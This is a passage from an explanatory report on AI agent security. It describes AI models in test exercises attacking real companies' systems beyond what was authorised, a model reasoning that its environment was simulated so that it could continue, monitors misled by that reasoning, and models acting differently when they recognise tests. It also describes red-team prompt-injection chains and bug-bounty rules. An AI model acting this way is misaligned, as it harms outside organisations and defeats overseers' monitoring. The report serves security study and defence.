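- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, changing the evidence that the internet was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous,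 at which point it stopped.

When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls, without the rest of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had two weaknesses: biased reasoning, which favours interpretations that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when that could do harm.

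Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

### Which failure caused the harm?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar sees the incidents mainly as failures of containment and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. The strongest evidence for this view is that closing the network connection would have prevented all four incidents, which Anthropic accepts. The people who wrote the exercises also failed to specify which systems the models could attack.

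The model matters too, because the misconfiguration would have had no effect if the model had stopped. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident with a task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

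A separate incident shows that a model can do similar harm without any misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

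The four incidents meet the definition of a combination, since removing either the misconfiguration or the model's actions would have prevented the harm. The misconfiguration let Claude reach real systems, and Claude attacked them because of biased reasoning and recklessness. Better recognition of planted instructions would not have helped, because there were none. The testers had the simplest and most reliable way to prevent the harm. TechSpot quotes Anthropic acknowledging that there was a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

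The internal research model came closest to providing the protection the network should have provided, because it decided to stop its attack. In July, Anthropic wrote that the behaviour it most wants is "recognizing that a target is real and stopping without being prompted", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

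Anthropic is trying to make such decisions more reliable through training. In some exercises, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get past the obstacle. Adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the November model was also less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

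Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have stopped the first three incidents. The classifiers that block hacking requests to Fable 5 would have stopped all three. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. An after-the-fact monitor based on Opus 4.8 would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. A second model is a less effective check if the first model's explanation can mislead it.

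### What high scores leave out

Prompt injection benchmarks test whether an agent follows instructions planted in content from outsiders. They don't test what happens when a bug makes an attacker's request look like the user's own, as ShadowPrompt did, so even a perfect score is little evidence that the agent would resist such an attack.

A model's score may also partly reflect another model's responses. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly related to hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test with the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through one of its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so a safeguard against users who want help with hacking had made some users' agents easier to hijack.

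Those 2,826 requests don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. The classifier determined which requests went to Opus 4.8, and the attacks in those requests may have been more effective. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the switch made almost no difference: attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time against the older model and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

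Developers may not notice such a switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one set of agent tests, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task, and the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response. A developer who had chosen Fable 5 for its robustness would need to check that log to learn which model had read a hostile page, though system-level controls apply to both models.

Companies that sell models also choose many of the tests and decide which results to emphasise. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6. Gray Swan later found that some tests labelled as running without extended reasoning had used it, and Anthropic corrected the results in its September report. Outside testers make mistakes too, so their involvement doesn't remove the need to publish methods in enough detail for others to check.

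Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2 showed strong signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this makes the model look safer than it is. These audits are separate from its prompt injection tests, but the same uncertainty applies to any test that a model can recognise.

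Anthropic published its models' poor results on the stronger Shade test and plans to make the test its main coding benchmark. This makes the improvement harder to dismiss as marketing, though the next version of Shade could change the results again.

### Shared defence

Developers that report large gains in robustness still use other defences. OpenAI writes in the Astra system card, "We view model alignment as the primary lever to prevent potential misaligned behavior", and calls monitoring "an additional layer of protection". It has added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

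Anthropic gives the two parts more equal weight. After the test incidents, it wrote that secure infrastructure "will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. It has also improved the isolation of its test environments and set stricter requirements for outside partners.

Microsoft's Nadella and the Google researchers who helped design CaMeL put more weight on controls outside the model. Both approaches still leave a useful role for the model. For example, CaMeL's policies can't determine which of two permitted recipients the user meant.

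The main disagreement is over which layer of defence should come first. OpenAI calls the model its "primary lever", at least for preventing misaligned behaviour, while David C would start with the system around it. For prompt injection, the Shade results support David C's order wherever a single successful attack would do serious harm. For ambiguous requests and other accidents within an agent's permissions, improving the model may prevent more harm than adding another rule.

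None of these companies claims that the model alone is enough. Anthropic's Boris Cherny made one of the most optimistic statements, that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic always runs its probes in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, even when users leave auto mode.

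## Where red teams look and how they rate what they find

A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find flaws before real attackers do. Feffer and Sinha surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and concluded that it was unclear what AI red teaming means or how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A team may attack the model, the application's code or the whole deployed system, and this choice largely determines whether it finds flaws that combine a software bug with a weakness in the agent.

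### Three kinds of testing

*Model testing* checks whether someone can make a model say or do something it shouldn't. NVIDIA describes this as people giving a model inputs to see whether its outputs deviate from acceptable standards. *Application testing* looks for flaws in code and settings. *System testing* attacks the finished product, with its real model, tools, permissions and data, to see what harm results.

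Separate tests of the model and the application can both miss a flaw that combines weaknesses in the two. One example is the shop whose website neutralises code in customers' reviews but not in the model's summary of them. A model test might show that the model follows one planted instruction in 100, which looks like a good result. Application testers might put a script in a review and see the site neutralise it. Someone testing the whole system would post a review containing planted instructions, open the summary page as a customer and, after enough attempts, see a script run.

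Application testers could catch this bug by treating the model's output as untrusted, but other combinations are harder to find. ForcedLeak depended on a domain that Salesforce had let expire, and code reviewers would have seen only an address that looked like the company's own. In AutoJack the model did nothing wrong, so testing it would not have revealed the problem.

System testing can miss a bug if the model refuses the planted instructions during the test. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write that testers must assume a model will produce arbitrary output if it receives untrusted input. Testers can apply this by temporarily replacing the model with a program that outputs whatever they choose. That shows what the bug allows, and a second round with the real model shows how often an attack would succeed.

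### What Microsoft's and NVIDIA's teams found

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. They recommend starting with the harm an attacker might cause and working backwards to how they could cause it. They found that attacks developed against a model alone may not work on a finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's databases and filters will probably miss important flaws.

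In one operation, the team used prompt injection to learn which internal functions an application had. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. The paper doesn't identify an ordinary bug, but the application probably gave model-written code too much access.

The paper's best-known security case, by contrast, involved a software bug but no model weakness. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media tool, with an SSRF bug that let an attacker upload a malicious video and make the server contact internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The attack would have worked without a model, so even a model that always recognised planted instructions would not have prevented it. The case shows why AI products need ordinary application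 testing.

In October 2025 NVIDIA's AI red team published its three most significant findings from several years of testing:

- **Applications run code that a model has written without isolating it properly.** NVIDIA recommends treating the model's reply as a request for one of a fixed set of permitted functions, or running the code in a sandbox.
- **Applications have loose permissions on the documents they retrieve for the model.** Some let users see documents they shouldn't, often because the application copied the documents with an account that could read everything. Others let too many people add documents. If the application retrieves emails, for instance, anyone can add text by sending one.
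- **Chat windows load images and links from the model's output.** Security researchers have known about this exit route since 2023, but NVIDIA's team still found it.

These findings cover all four places where a bug can occur relative to the model. NVIDIA gives no counts, so the ranking reflects the team's judgement. But running model-written code was also the most common problem in Ma and colleagues' collection.

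For the third problem, NVIDIA recommends allowing images only from approved sites, showing users the full address of a link, or removing active content from the model's output. As a last resort, the application can switch off active content entirely. CamoLeak and SearchLeak later showed how data can leak through an approved site.

Researchers have also examined the tools that programmers use. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* lists an article on exploiting coding assistants, dated a week after the three findings. Adversa AI's tests of command filters, AutoJack and the attack on Cline's release process all followed in 2026. An attacker who takes over one of these tools may reach a programmer's files or the software that other people install.

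### AI programs as testers

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of an attack, runs them and uses models to score the replies. A model may respond differently each time, so running many attempts also lets the team estimate how often an attack works. In January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues still relied on people to set priorities and design attacks on whole systems.

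AI programs now do some of that work. CodeWall's tester broke into McKinsey's Lilli, but one success doesn't show how such programs compare with conventional scanners. AgentFuzz provides a better comparison. It uses a language model to write its test requests, and it found more than three times as many flaws as LLMSmith in the same agents. But AgentFuzz also runs the agents, which LLMSmith doesn't, so the language model may not account for the whole difference.

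AI has also made it much easier to produce bug reports. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that a surge in reports had overwhelmed some organisations, and that the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, had stopped accepting new reports. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), many AI-assisted reports were poor or described flaws that attackers couldn't exploit in practice. Google responded by basing its Android and Chrome rewards more on quality and real-world effect.

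A tester may find that an application has an SSRF bug and that its model sometimes follows planted instructions. To establish that the two combine, the tester also has to show that the model's output can reach the bug and cause harm.

### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties are rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Under their published rules, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pay for reports of prompt injection only if the injection has a harmful effect. Anthropic's main programme doesn't mention prompt injection.

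Google reserves its top category for attacks that change a victim's account or data and clearly affect security, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek puts the highest base reward at $20,000, for attacks on flagship products such as Gemini, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000. heise online's *Google* reports that prompt injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account, but that making Gemini say something foolish doesn't qualify.

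**Microsoft** also pays up to $30,000. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $20,000 for SSRF and $8,000 for XSS, but excludes prompt injection that affects only the person doing it and attacks that only reveal the system prompt. The program originally covered three AI-specific types of flaw. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reports that it expanded to 14, including most of the common web bugs. Microsoft normally rejects reports of links that redirect users to another site, but accepts them if another flaw makes the result more serious.

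OpenAI comes closest to paying for prompt injection alone, because its rules don't require an ordinary bug as well. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of an attacker's text making someone else's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check but excludes less reliable attacks, which can still be dangerous if an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI's separate security programme covers conventional vulnerabilities, and staff can move reports between the two.

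**Anthropic** limits its main programme to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes problems with model content and responses, including jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safety rules). Researchers must normally report each flaw separately, but can combine several if they need the whole chain to show the harm. Flaws in the automated GitHub jobs of covered projects count as less important unless the researcher shows that they affect a core product. To get a higher rating for a problem like Cline's, a researcher would therefore need to trace it from the issue-sorting agent to the software releases. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a separate, invitation-only programme for testing its models' safety systems.

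Reports of customers' mistakes are less likely to earn a reward. Microsoft may reject flaws that depend on a user's settings, and its Microsoft 365 Copilot contest in early 2026 excluded insecure agents that users had built. Microsoft can't repair every customer's agent, but an agent with far too many permissions can do as much harm as one with an SSRF bug.

### Two scores for one Excel flaw

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, so the score for a combination depends on how much of the agent's contribution the rater includes. Microsoft's advisory of 10 March 2026 gives CVE-2026-26144, the Excel XSS bug that might make Copilot leak data, a score of 7.5 (high). The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, rates the same bug 4.7 (medium), according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26144* (2026).

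| CVSS question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Does the victim have to do anything? | No | Yes |
| Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component? | No | Yes |
| How serious is the loss of secrecy? | High | Low |

Both scores are current. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) dates Microsoft's score to 10 March and NVD's analysis to 13 March. Microsoft's entry in the CVE catalogue still gave 7.5 after an update on 19 June, so the 4.7 is NVD's separate assessment, not a correction by Microsoft. NVD marks its own score as primary, which may be why some catalogues show only NVD's.

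Neither organisation explains the difference. Microsoft's answers match its warning that Copilot could leak data without a click. NVD's answers would fit an ordinary XSS attack in which the victim opens a file and loses a limited amount of information. NVD may therefore have rated the bug without considering Copilot, though its published answers don't confirm this.

Under the CVSS formula, Microsoft's score of 7.5 would fall to 6.5 if only its answer about user interaction changed, and to 5.3 if only its answer about confidentiality changed. The amount of data an attacker could get therefore affects the score more than whether the victim has to click. When an agent is involved, that amount depends largely on what the agent can read.

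Some catalogues mix up the two assessments. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* combines NVD's 4.7 with Microsoft's temporal score of 6.5, which adjusts the basic score for factors such as whether a fix exists. That adjustment can't raise a score, so the 6.5 can't have been derived from the 4.7. vuln.today's *365 Apps CVE-2026-26144* (2026) attributes the 7.5 to NVD and states that no patch is available, although Microsoft released one the day it disclosed the bug.

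Prompt injection flaws can also receive a CVE number and a score. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 7.1, that let instructions hidden in emails or files manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot's summaries. The CVE number identifies a flaw in that product, not a general weakness of language models.

### OWASP's proposed score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. It takes the CVSS score of the underlying flaw and adds an uplift for the agent:

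uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total for the agent's traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The person rating the flaw gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, such as acting without approval, using powerful tools and keeping memories between sessions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. Finally, the rater adds the uplift to the CVSS score and multiplies the sum by 1, 0.83 or 0.67, depending on how strong the existing protections are.

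OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection bug with a CVSS score of 8.0. The bug is already dangerous in a simple reporting tool, but an agent might read the database and email its contents to a competitor. If the agent's traits total 6.5 and someone has demonstrated the attack, the uplift is 2 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 1.3. That raises the score to 9.3, which is critical.

The same agent would raise a flaw's score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP says the owner should then restrict the agent, for example by removing tools or requiring more approvals, because patching the flaw barely changes the risk score. Restricting the agent also protects against other bugs. But in a true combination, fixing the bug stops the harm, so a score that barely changes after the fix would be misleading.

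The formula also rates the agent's traits rather than the route of attack, so a bug that an attacker can exploit without the model may get the same increase in score as one combined with a weakness in the agent. OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, but strong protections would reduce the SQL injection example from 9.3 to 6.2, below its CVSS score of 8.0. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier used for this reduction as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

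AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0, so it can't use either of the Excel scores, which follow version 3.1. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems reached through it. This separation already helps in rating bugs that involve agents, since a small bug in one program may let an attacker use an agent's access to another program.

Scoring each bug twice, with and without the agent, would also show defenders how much of the danger they could remove by restricting the agent. AppOmni made a similar comparison for the ServiceNow impersonation, but in words rather than scores.

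### Who publishes the findings

Many of the published attack chains come from companies that sell protection against them, including AppOmni, LayerX, Varonis and Invariant Labs. The affected companies confirmed and repaired many of the flaws. But the security companies benefit when a flaw sounds new and severe, which is a reason to check whether a report describes what researchers did or what an attacker might have done.

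The published cases also overrepresent popular products. VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports OWASP's finding that the number of security advisories for a product seems to depend not only on its autonomy but also on how widely people use it and how active its community is. Researchers may therefore have repeatedly found flaws in Microsoft's Copilot partly because many people use it. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so nobody can calculate how often such attempts succeed.

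Few of the published chains have a confirmed victim. The strongest candidate is the unauthorised release of Cline, but the evidence doesn't prove that the attacker used the agent. Some catalogues make attacks seem more common than the evidence suggests. Wiz's AI-written entry *CVE-2026-26144* repeats reports that attackers had exploited the Excel bug, but Microsoft and the US cybersecurity agency CISA record no exploitation.

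Real attacks may also go unnoticed. When an agent leaks data through an image, the victim may see only a normal reply, and the image request may go to a service that the company has approved. In the Dialogflow case, customers' logs would not have shown that the shared program had been replaced. A vendor's statement that it knows of no attacks is therefore stronger evidence if the vendor says which records it checked and whether an attack would have left a trace in them.
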